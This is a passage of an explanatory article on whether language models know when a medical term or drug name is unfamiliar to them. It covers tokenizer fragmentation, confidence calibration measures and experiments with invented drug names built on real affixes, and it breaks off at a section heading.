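# Do language models know when a rare technical term is beyond them?

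## What it takes to know that a term is unfamiliar

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following statistical patterns learned from an enormous body of existing text, its training text. If a pharmacist asks one what tiopronin is for, it may answer correctly that the drug prevents kidney stones in people with cystinuria, an inherited disorder that causes high levels of the amino acid cystine in the urine. It may invent an answer, such as that tiopronin is an antibiotic for bladder infections. Or it may reply that it does not know the name, which researchers call an abstention. Many replies fall in between, because the model can add a hedge, wording that marks a statement as uncertain, to a correct or invented answer.

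A model that invents a use for a drug gives the pharmacist false information, while one that abstains leaves her to check a reference book. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, score both responses zero. One exception, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), scores an abstention above a wrong guess and reports how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer. It is still an open question whether a model becomes less confident when given a technical term it knows nothing about. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, which has thousands of drug names, eponyms (syndromes named after people) and catalogue codes, many of them rare in ordinary text.

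### Tokens and fragmentation

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. One common method for building this vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while the tokenizer splits rare words into shorter pieces, which is called fragmentation.

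Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, give the example of "anticholinergic", the word for drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The tokenizer splits it into Ant, ich, olin and ergic. A physician would split it into anti-, cholin- and -ergic, but the tokenizer splits words by frequency rather than meaning, and only -ergic stays whole.

Tokenizers break up words more often in medical text than in ordinary prose. Balde, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization*, compared news stories with abstracts from PubMed, the index of biomedical papers. The tokenizer of Llama-3.1, an open model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, split 12% of the words in the news stories more than three times, against 25% in the abstracts. For Llama-2, with about 32,000 tokens, the figures were 21% and 35%. The larger vocabulary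 reduced the splitting in both kinds of text but left the gap between them almost as wide.

### Rarity, fragmentation and form

How often a term appears, how many pieces a model splits it into, and how much its form reveals about its meaning are separate properties. Cholesterol is one of the most familiar words in medicine, yet Balde and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 splits it into three pieces. Similarly, a rare word's meaning can sometimes be guessed from its form. The main kinds of medical term combine these properties differently.

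| Term | Frequency in text | Pieces | What the form reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| amoxicillin, a drug name with a standard affix | high | usually a few | a penicillin antibiotic, from -cillin |
| tiopronin, a drug name without one | low | usually several | at most a hint of sulphur, from tio- |
| Cronkhite–Canada syndrome, an eponym | low | an unusual surname in fragments, two ordinary words whole | only that it is a syndrome |
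| HP:0001337, the identifier for tremor in a catalogue of clinical features | low, though "tremor" itself is common | many | only the catalogue |

The eponym can mislead because "Canada" refers to one of the two physicians who described the disease, not to the country. Llama-2's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so the identifier consists of very common tokens in a very rare order. A drug affix, by contrast, lets a model name the right class for a drug that its training text never mentioned, so a correct answer about the class is weak evidence that the name is familiar to the model.

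An unfamiliar term may be rare, new or made up. A rare term is real but seldom appears in the training text. A new term, such as the name of a drug approved after the developers gathered that text, is also real but does not appear in it at all. Experimenters invent made-up terms for tests. A model working from memory has no record of a new or made-up drug name, so the reply "no such drug exists" claims too much in both cases. The accurate reply is that the model does not recognise the name.

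Even a single appearance in the training text seems to matter. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched for exact names in the training text of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish that text in full. On multiple-choice questions, where blind guessing scores 25%, the largest model got 92% right for frequent names and 68% for names that occur exactly once. When the model was asked whether its own answers were correct, its judgements were right 92% of the time for the frequent names and 67% for the names seen once. For questions about events later than the training text, its judgements were right about 54% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. This last set was made harder by removing every question that any of three OLMo models could answer in open form, and it concerns recent events, not vocabulary. The decline across the three groups is still what one would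 expect if self-assessment depends on whether the material appeared in the training text.

Recognising a term also differs from knowing facts about it. A model may treat tiopronin as a familiar drug name and still get the dose wrong. It may also say something true about a drug name ending in -cillin that it has never seen before. A test of facts alone cannot distinguish these cases. To abstain well, a model needs some signal of both whether the name is familiar and whether it can get the particular fact right.

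### The long tail

The long tail is the very many names and facts that each appear only a handful of times in text, unlike the few that appear everywhere. Two studies from 2022 showed how badly models of the time handled it.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in the models' training text that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question "Where was Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand. The counts were rough, because only a third of the 300 documents that the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

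Human annotators with the source text in front of them did best on questions about obscure subjects, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. The group also trained a smaller model after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents, which points to a causal link between relevant documents and accuracy. Extrapolating from the trend across model sizes, the group estimated that good performance on rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters.

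Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, generated 14,000 questions from the database Wikidata and measured the popularity of their subjects by Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 davinci-003, the strongest of the ten models tested, correctly answered 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, compared with 16% for a much smaller model with 20 billion parameters. Size helped mainly with popular subjects. Some of the right answers needed no stored fact, since a model can often guess a person's nationality from the name, much as it can guess a drug's class from an affix.

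Later models are more accurate, but they still do worse on rare subjects than on popular ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write about rivers, natural disasters and car models, and checked each statement against Wikipedia. The pages supported 74–88% of its statements about popular subjects, depending on the domain, and 50–63% of those about rare ones. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figure for rare subjects was 25–43%. Part of GPT-5's gap probably comes from the checking, because a short page on an obscure river cannot confirm much. Adding search results as evidence reduced the gap from 14–25 percentage points to 8–14.

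The likely cause has changed more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage and recall separately in 13 models. It tested storage by giving the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing fact and having it complete the passage, and recall by asking about the fact without the passage. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, against 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Letting it reason before answering cut that gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

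This goes against the 2022 expectation that larger models would improve little on rare facts, at least encyclopaedic ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. It tested 32 models on 1,094 questions drawn from web pages that ordinary quality filters discard, each with two conflicting published answers. The three strongest models failed to give an acceptable answer to only 2–3% of the questions, though they gave both answers to only about half. However, an obscure page can have a famous subject, and one question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth.

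Neither result covers much specialist vocabulary. A drug that appears in a few package leaflets is probably a harder case than anything with its own Wikipedia page. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), still lists low-frequency and domain-specific knowledge among the models' persistent failures.

### Where to look for confidence

Accuracy figures leave open whether confidence falls along with accuracy, and researchers look for confidence in four different places.

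Token probabilities come from inside the model. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product

$$P(a_1 \ldots a_n \mid q)=P(a_1 \mid q)\times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1)\times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1 \ldots a_{n-1}).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the tokens of the answer, and each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens already written. Because every extra token shrinks the product, researchers often take the $n$-th root, which gives an average per token. That average can mislead for a long technical term, because the first token almost determines the later ones.

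Experimenters can measure agreement among repeated answers without access to the model's internals. They ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and count how often the most common answer appears. If seven out of ten replies say tiopronin is used for kidney stones, agreement is 0.7. Agreement falls with unfamiliarity, but not very far. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the largest model's most common choice made up 97% of its answers for frequent names, 82% for names seen once, and 79–80% for events later than its training text, where its accuracy was about 44%.

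A stated percentage is a number that the model writes on request ("I am 80% sure"). The fourth place is hedging in ordinary prose, such as "I believe" or "you may want to check this", and its extreme form is declining to answer. The four can diverge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that token probabilities may match accuracy well while stated percentages do not, or the reverse. The pharmacist sees only the text, so she can judge the model's confidence only from the percentage and the hedging.

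### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right: of all answers given at 80%, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

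where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, acc the share of them that are right and conf their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

A model might answer ten questions about drugs, with 90% confidence in five answers and 60% confidence in the other five. If four of the first five and two of the second five are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

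Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

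Other confidence figures on the same ten answers produce either property without the other.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (four right), 60% on five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1 |

The flat 60% is an example from Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answer to check. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a pattern like the 95%/85% one, with strong discrimination but poor calibration, in several open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points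 out. A developer can therefore rescale the numbers without losing any separation, but no rescaling will make a flat 60% show which answers are more likely to be wrong. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the percentages that models state are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative.

In practice, discrimination is moderate. Yona and colleagues put typical AUROC values for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions. At an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the errors to 5% by abstaining also meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

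For unfamiliar terms, an evaluation can also compare known terms with unknown ones, instead of right answers with wrong ones. The aim is then selectivity, which means abstaining on the unknown terms while still answering about the known ones. An overall calibration figure is a poor measure of this. If a test has 1,000 questions and only 20 concern terms that the model has never encountered, the model can answer all 20 wrongly at 90% confidence and add at most 0.018 to its expected calibration error (ECE).

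## How splitting long terms distorts confidence scores

A long medical term in a model's answer spans several tokens, so a confidence score built from token probabilities has to combine several of them into one number. Some ways of combining them can give an uncertain answer a high score. Ren and colleagues described this problem in a January 2026 comparison of 27 ways to estimate confidence in a diagnosis.

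### Twenty-seven measures on three sets of cases

The cases came from three datasets. DDXPlus contains records of synthetic patients, which the group turned into 171 doctor–patient dialogues. MediTOD provided 231 real-world dialogues, and MedQA provided 181 cases from medical licensing exams. The group removed MedQA's answer options, so the model had to name the diagnosis itself.

Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then all of each patient's information, where 1% meant a single exchange or sentence. Ten of the measures use token probabilities, 13 use agreement among repeated answers, and four ask the model to judge its own answer. OpenAI does not expose GPT-4.1's internals, so the group could not run the token-based measures on it. The table gives the AUROC of the best measure of each kind.

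| Model and cases | Token probabilities | Agreement | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, DDXPlus | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1, MediTOD | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | – | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | – | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | – | 0.67 | 0.64 |

On the two sets of dialogues, token probabilities did little better than chance, and the confidence percentages the models stated did best. On the exam cases, token probabilities did better than the stated percentages.

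The group also checked whether confidence rises with accuracy as the patient reveals more. For Llama-3.1, a score based on the per-token average followed accuracy closely on MedQA (a correlation of 0.98) but loosely on DDXPlus (0.51) and MediTOD (0.43). Asking the model for a percentage gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with Llama-3.1 and 0.98 to 0.99 with GPT-4.1. Each correlation is based on only six points, one per information level, and even a correlation of 0.79 was not statistically significant.

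Ren and colleagues attribute the poor performance of token probabilities partly to the splitting of long specialist terms. They give one worked example but do not compare long terms with short ones. Splitting cannot explain all the results, because MedQA is also full of specialist terms and token probabilities did best there.

### One doubtful piece among five

In the example, the model wrongly diagnoses "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which is split into five pieces, four for "anticholinergic" and one for "toxicity". The model assigns a very low probability to the first piece, "Ant". Given that piece, the remaining four are highly probable, so the average across all five is 0.754.

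Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose the five pieces have probabilities of 0.20, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.90. Then

$$\text{mean}=\frac{0.20+0.95+0.97+0.98+0.90}{5}=0.80,$$

$$\text{product}=0.20\times0.95\times0.97\times0.98\times0.90\approx0.16,$$

and the fifth root of the product, the geometric mean, is about 0.70. Nearly all of the doubt about the diagnosis is in the first number. The other four mostly reflect how well the model can finish spelling a word it has started.

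The distortion grows with the number of pieces a term is split into. If the first piece has probability $p$ and the remaining $n-1$ each have probability 1, the mean is $(p+n-1)/n$ and the geometric mean is $p^{1/n}$. With $p=0.20$, going from two pieces to ten raises the mean from 0.60 to 0.92 and the geometric mean from 0.45 to 0.85, even though the probability of the whole term stays at 0.20.

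The same thing happens outside medicine. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) shows the token probabilities for "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" as an absurd reply to a request to explain Obama. The probabilities are near zero up to "Harry Potter" and close to the maximum from "Philosopher" onwards. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports a similar pattern in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with the false passages marked. The first token of a false passage is far easier to detect than the later ones.

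This suggests measuring confidence from only the first token of the answer. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probability over the 100 most likely first tokens. They tested three models with 7–8 billion parameters on 2,000 general-knowledge questions. The first-token score had a mean AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for agreement in meaning among repeated answers and 0.70 for the models' stated percentages. Its advantage over agreement was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, but it needs one answer instead of eleven.

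Judging a model's confidence by the first piece of a term may work less well for medical terms. According to Balde and colleagues, Llama-3.1 starts both "antipyretics" and "antidepressant" with the piece "ant", so a model could be confident in the first piece while still undecided between quite different kinds of drug.

Replies in full sentences can also distort confidence scores by repeating the term from the question. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness*, 84.5% of ordinary replies to requests for an explanation began with part of the name in the request. If a reply to the pharmacist begins "Tiopronin is", the model has copied the name from her question, so its confidence in the pieces of that name is not evidence that it knows the drug.

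Taking the least probable token would give 0.20 in the invented example. But *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this minimum can also flag a rare but correct name or an unusual split. Their method averages the scores of the pieces within each word, then averages each pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest result, so a word split into many pieces counts no more than a short one.

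With the invented numbers, though, "anticholinergic" averages 0.775 and the pair comes to 0.84, higher than the plain mean. The word's average still hides the low score of its first piece. The method helps in some settings. With Llama-2, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 on a reading-comprehension test, against 0.75 for the minimum, but it scored slightly lower than the minimum on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

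### The penalty for length

Multiplying the probabilities of a term's pieces lets a doubtful piece lower the score, but it also gives correct terms lower scores just because they are long. If a model gives every piece a probability of 0.95, an answer of two pieces scores 0.90 and one of eight pieces scores 0.66.

The product of the token probabilities correctly gives the probability of one exact wording. But "anticholinergic toxicity", "anticholinergic poisoning" and "anticholinergic syndrome" can all express the same diagnosis, and the model divides its probability among them. The product for any one wording can therefore be low even when the diagnosis has a high total probability across all wordings.

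*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in machine translation, where longer outputs are not generally worse. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, confidence based on the product fell as translations grew longer, while confidence based on per-token averages rose. Three automatic measures of translation quality barely changed with length.

Their correction fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the number of tokens $|y|$, and keeps only what the line does not explain:

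$$u_{\text{corrected}}=u-(\alpha|y|+\beta).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be estimated from a sample of the model's own outputs without knowing the correct answers. Where length affects quality, the correction needs a second line fitted to graded outputs. In the group's maths problems, for example, longer solutions were more often wrong.

Single medical terms may well belong to this second case. A term that splits into many pieces is often rare, so a correction that removed every effect of length could also remove a real warning that the model may not know the term.

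### When a common disease crowds out a rare one

Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids this arithmetic, because the evaluator can compare whole diagnoses. But it has a different weakness, which Ren and colleagues illustrate with a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all plausible, so repeated answers should vary. But the model outputs "flu" almost every time because flu dominates its training text, so agreement is high.

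Agreement measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, not how often patients with these symptoms have the disease. If all ten answers are "flu", agreement is 1.0, even when the patient has a rare fever syndrome whose name the model never produces. This error comes from the long tail of rare diseases rather than from splitting, since "flu" is a very short term.

### MedConf

Ren and colleagues responded with MedConf, a method that uses neither token probabilities nor repeated answers. The model first names a diagnosis. A search program then looks it up in PubMed, textbooks, Wikipedia and the clinical reference StatPearls, and returns the 15 most relevant passages. The model uses these to list the expected symptoms and how important each one is. It compares the list with what the patient has said, marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted, and gives a confidence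 from 0 to 100. A patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever might have appendicitis, but MedConf gives that diagnosis a confidence of only 30 because decisive symptoms are missing.

MedConf had the highest AUROC for both models on all three datasets, between 0.67 and 0.80. Its lead over the best existing measure ranged from 0.02 to 0.11. However, another measure sometimes tracked accuracy more closely as information accumulated. With GPT-4.1 on DDXPlus, MedConf's correlation with accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.99 for asking the model for a percentage.

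The search step seems to help. Without it, Llama-3.1's AUROC on DDXPlus was 0.67. The paper gives two figures for the full method on these cases, 0.722 and 0.772, so the search adds either about 0.05 or about 0.10.

The group also ran simulated consultations in which the model kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold.

| Confidence measure | Average number of utterances | Correct diagnoses |
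|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated percentage | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

The mean token probability passed its threshold far too early. Inflated averages would have this effect, although a badly chosen threshold would too.

MedConf helps only indirectly with unfamiliar terms, because it checks whether the patient's symptoms fit the diagnosis, not whether the model has learned what the diagnosis means. A model could score a syndrome it had stored nothing about if it were given the right passages.

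### Adding whole medical words to the vocabulary

Another approach is to avoid splitting the terms. Balde and colleagues added medical words to the vocabularies of four open models and tested how well the models summarised medical abstracts. Each new token's internal representation started as the average of its old pieces' representations. The group then trained the models further on 20,000 PubMed abstracts so they could learn to use the new tokens.

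Byte-pair encoding makes this harder because it merges only two units at a time. To build "cholesterol" from "cho", "le" and "sterol", Llama-3.1 first needs the unit "chole", which is otherwise useless. One of the group's techniques avoids these intermediate units.

The new words helped most where medical words were split the most. The group took the tenth of each test set with the most fragmented medical words and scored each summary by its overlap with a human-written one. For Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, the better of two techniques beat the original model in 14 of 16 comparisons. In those 14, the average gain was about 9% for Llama-2 and 15% for Llama-3.1.

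Part of the gain came from the extra training. Models that had this training but no new words beat the original models in 11 of the 16 comparisons. At least one technique for adding words beat the training-only version in 13 of the 16, though picking the best of several techniques favours the new words. Added words beat both the original and the training-only version in 7 of 12 comparisons for Qwen-2, but in only one of 12 for Mistral. Medical experts who read 30 pairs of summaries judged 93% of those from the adapted models faithful to the source, compared with 83% of those from the originals.

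The group measured the quality of summaries, not confidence. Encoding a word as one token would remove the distortion within that word, because the mean, geometric mean and product of a single number are all the same, but it would not give the model knowledge it lacks about the word. A summariser also works from the source text, so better summaries do not show that the model knows more about the terms.

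### Overconfidence without any splitting

In multiple-choice tests, the answer is a single letter, which the tokenizer can't split. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The probability of the chosen letter had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for the model's stated percentage. Token probabilities did better for every model, whereas they ranked last in the open-ended dialogues of Ren and colleagues. Splitting may account for some of this difference, but the two tests also used different questions and models.

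A one-letter answer does not guarantee a useful score either. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two open models the hospital records of 660 patients and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The models answered A for yes or B for no. The probabilities of these letters distinguished patients with a condition from those without it no better than chance (mean AUROC 0.50).

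Stated confidence can also be far too high when no long term is involved. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models chose this option only 16–38% of the time. LLaMA-3 stated 97% confidence on average, while the average probability of its chosen letter was 28%, close to the 25% of an even split among four options. The low rates of abstention partly reflect the option's wording, since the questions still contained all their original information. The gap between 97% and 28% does not depend on that wording, and splitting long terms cannot have caused it.

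Splitting a term distorts some measures of a model's confidence, but this doesn't show that splitting causes ignorance. The averages for "anticholinergic toxicity" would mislead even if the model knew everything about the condition, and models know cholesterol well even though the word is split into three pieces. Rare terms are usually both heavily split and poorly known, so a correlation between splitting and errors cannot show whether the errors come from splitting or from lack of exposure. An experiment would have to change how a term is split while keeping the model's exposure to it the same. The available evidence on drug names does not favour splitting as the cause, since in tests with invented names a model's reliance on the affix was unrelated to how the tokenizer had split the name.

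## Invented drug names with real endings

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used invented drug names with familiar endings, such as -cillin, to find out how much of what a language model writes about a drug comes from the ending of its name alone.

### How drug names carry their class

Drug companies cannot choose generic names freely. In the United States, a council sponsored by the American Medical Association and two other organisations assigns them, and the World Health Organization (WHO) assigns international names. According to WHO's *Health products policy and standards*, national and international names are now identical, with rare exceptions.

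Most of these names contain an affix, usually at the end, that marks the drug's class. As Karet explains in *How Do Drugs Get Named?* (2019), the -tinib in imatinib shows that the drug blocks tyrosine kinases, a group of enzymes. The longer ending -citinib narrows this to one family, the Janus kinases. There are more than 600 such endings. According to the AMA's *United States Adopted Names naming guidelines*, the front of the name has no meaning and only distinguishes the drug from others in its class. The AMA calls the class ending a "stem", but Mo and colleagues use that word for the front of the name. In their terms, ampicillin has the stem ampi- and the affix -cillin.

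A reader who knows the endings can therefore often name the class of a drug she has never heard of. *Strengthening Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance by Using International Nonproprietary Name (INN) Stems* (Balocco, Aronson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of montelukast, whose ending, -lukast, identifies it as a leukotriene receptor antagonist, a type of asthma medicine. *What's in a Name?* (Serafini, Cargnin and colleagues, 2021), a review with the same main title as the experiment, presents the endings as a learning aid for students.

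The method has gaps because a drug's name doesn't always indicate its class. Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2015) found in *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* that 43 of 71 randomly sampled international drug names used the preferred affix as WHO defines it. Most of the other names probably give no clue to the class, but a few drug names give a false one. Virginiamycin, an antibiotic, contains vir, the marker for antivirals. Stanozolol, an anabolic steroid, ends in -olol like the beta-blockers used for high blood pressure.

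Even the correct class is little help in predicting an individual drug's risks. Balocco and colleagues report 3.16 fatal cases of muscle breakdown per million prescriptions of cerivastatin, compared with 0.19 for other statins. Cerivastatin left the market in 2001.

### Ampicillin, dimicillin, dimiglimto

Mo and colleagues started from an AMA list of affixes, each with an example drug, and kept 653 real drugs. They invented two names to match each drug.

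| Name | Front | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | real | real |
| dimicillin | invented | real |
| dimiglimto | invented | invented |

The invented first parts of the names came from an earlier study of made-up treatments by some of the same researchers and do not appear in Wikipedia or the Merriam-Webster dictionary. The group also searched Google for each name with a real ending to make sure no such drug existed.

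In the multiple-choice task, the model had to answer "What is dimicillin?" The options were the definition that fits the affix, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug".

The question in the open-ended task was whether the drug was effective and appropriate for treating a condition. The condition was always one that the real drug treats, so the question about dimiglimto implied that it was a medicine for that condition. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each reply treated the name as a real medication. Its judgments matched human labels in 92.3% of 300 cases.

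The ten models included Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and several models with about 7 billion. Three had extra medical training. In both tasks, the ending alone was enough to change the answer. The models defined names like dimicillin as members of a drug class, and accepted them, more often than they did names like dimiglimto.

The paper's breakdowns for three of the smaller models, pooled over all 653 drugs, give the following shares.

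| Model | Picked the class definition: real names | Picked the class definition: invented names, real ending | Treated as real: real names | Treated as real: invented names, real ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43% | 23% | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54% | 25% | 74% | 36% |
| Meditron3-7B | 63% | 33% | 86% | 71% |

Random guessing among four options would pick the class definition 25% of the time, so the multiple-choice shares for invented names are not high in themselves. But they are averages over hundreds of endings, some of which worked far better than others. The strongest endings belonged to classes of inhibitors with very predictable meanings, such as the PARP inhibitors used against cancer, whose names end in -parib. The paper describes such reliable endings as few in its main text but as widespread in its appendix.

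Larger models relied on the endings more in the multiple-choice task. The Llama model and the Gemini models chose the class definition for invented names more often than the 7-billion-parameter models did. One would expect this if larger models have learned the naming system better, and it means that size alone does not make a model more cautious about unfamiliar names.

Medical training made the open-ended results worse. Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, both built from the Qwen model in the table, accepted real names, names like dimicillin and even names like dimiglimto at similar rates. Meditron's acceptance rate was 12 percentage points higher than Qwen's for real names, but 35 points higher for invented names with real endings. Training on text full of real drug names may teach a model to treat any unfamiliar word in a medical question as a drug, although the study did not test this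 explanation.

Mo and colleagues also tried a question with no condition or answer options ("What is dimicillin?") and names that joined an affix to an everyday word, such as "tablecillin". Models still tended to describe medicines. Meditron was the most likely to do so, and OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of OLMo trained to reason before it answers, was the least likely.

Asking the models to reason step by step also led them to accept fewer invented names and choose "non-existent drug" more often, but they rejected slightly more real drugs too. Part of the improvement therefore came from a general shift towards rejection, which reduces errors on invented names without making the models better at telling them from real ones. Such a shift would probably affect rare real names without a standard affix, such as tiopronin, before most others.

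### Three scores for one name

A model could answer correctly about ampicillin by using the name's ending or facts it learned about ampicillin itself. To separate the two, Mo and colleagues replaced the front of each real name, the ending, or both with invented parts, and measured how the model's probabilities changed. In the subscripts, the first letter stands for the front of the name and the second for the ending, with R for real and N for invented. For example, $p_{NR}$ is the probability for an invented front with the real ending, as in dimicillin. In the multiple-choice task, $p$ is the probability of the class definition, and in the open-ended task it is the probability of "Yes" rather than "No".

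The group made ten sets of invented variants for each drug and averaged the results:

$$\text{Affix score}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{p_{NR}^{(i)}-p_{NN}^{(i)}}{p_{RR}^{(i)}-p_{NN}^{(i)}}$$

$$\text{Stem score}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{p_{RN}^{(i)}-p_{NN}^{(i)}}{p_{RR}^{(i)}-p_{NN}^{(i)}}$$

$$\text{Holistic score}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{p_{RR}^{(i)}-p_{NR}^{(i)}-p_{RN}^{(i)}+p_{NN}^{(i)}}{p_{RR}^{(i)}-p_{NN}^{(i)}}$$

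The three scores are shares of the total difference between the real name and a fully invented one. The affix score is the share that the real ending produces alone, and the stem score is the share that the real front produces alone. The holistic score is the remaining share, which appears only when the real front and the real ending occur together. The three always add up to 1.

In an invented example with a single set of variants, a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the ending is real, 0.3 when only the front is real and 0.2 when neither is. The total difference is 0.7. The affix score is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.71, the stem score is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.14, and the holistic score is (0.9 − 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.2)/0.7 = 0.14. This model would rely mostly on the ending. If the two middle probabilities were both 0.25, the holistic score would be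 0.86, and the answer would depend on the whole name.

Mo and colleagues labelled a drug "no signal" if the total difference was not reliably above 0.1 across the ten variants. They labelled each remaining drug by its highest score if that score led by at least 0.1, and "mixed" otherwise.

| Model and task | Affix | Holistic | Stem | Mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
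| OLMo, open-ended | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen, open-ended | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Meditron, open-ended | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

Between 39 and 206 of the 653 real drugs (6% to 32%) were thus affix-dependent. The affix mattered more in the multiple-choice task, where the answer is the drug's class. In that task, the models were about as accurate on affix-dependent drugs as on holistic ones. OLMo chose the right definition for 74% of the affix-dependent drugs and 76% of the holistic ones, and Qwen did so for 80% and 79%.

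The largest group is often "no signal". *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), an article from Ai2, which develops OLMo, interprets this group as drugs for which the model showed no real sign of specific knowledge. That is a fair reading in the multiple-choice task, since OLMo picked the right definition for only 21% of these drugs. It is less safe in the open-ended task, where Meditron has 474 "no signal" drugs mainly because it answers "Yes" for almost every string, which leaves no difference to measure. A "No" can also mean that the drug is real but unsuitable for the condition.

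The scores require access to a model's probabilities, so Mo and colleagues could not compute them for many closed models.

### Rare drugs and the affix

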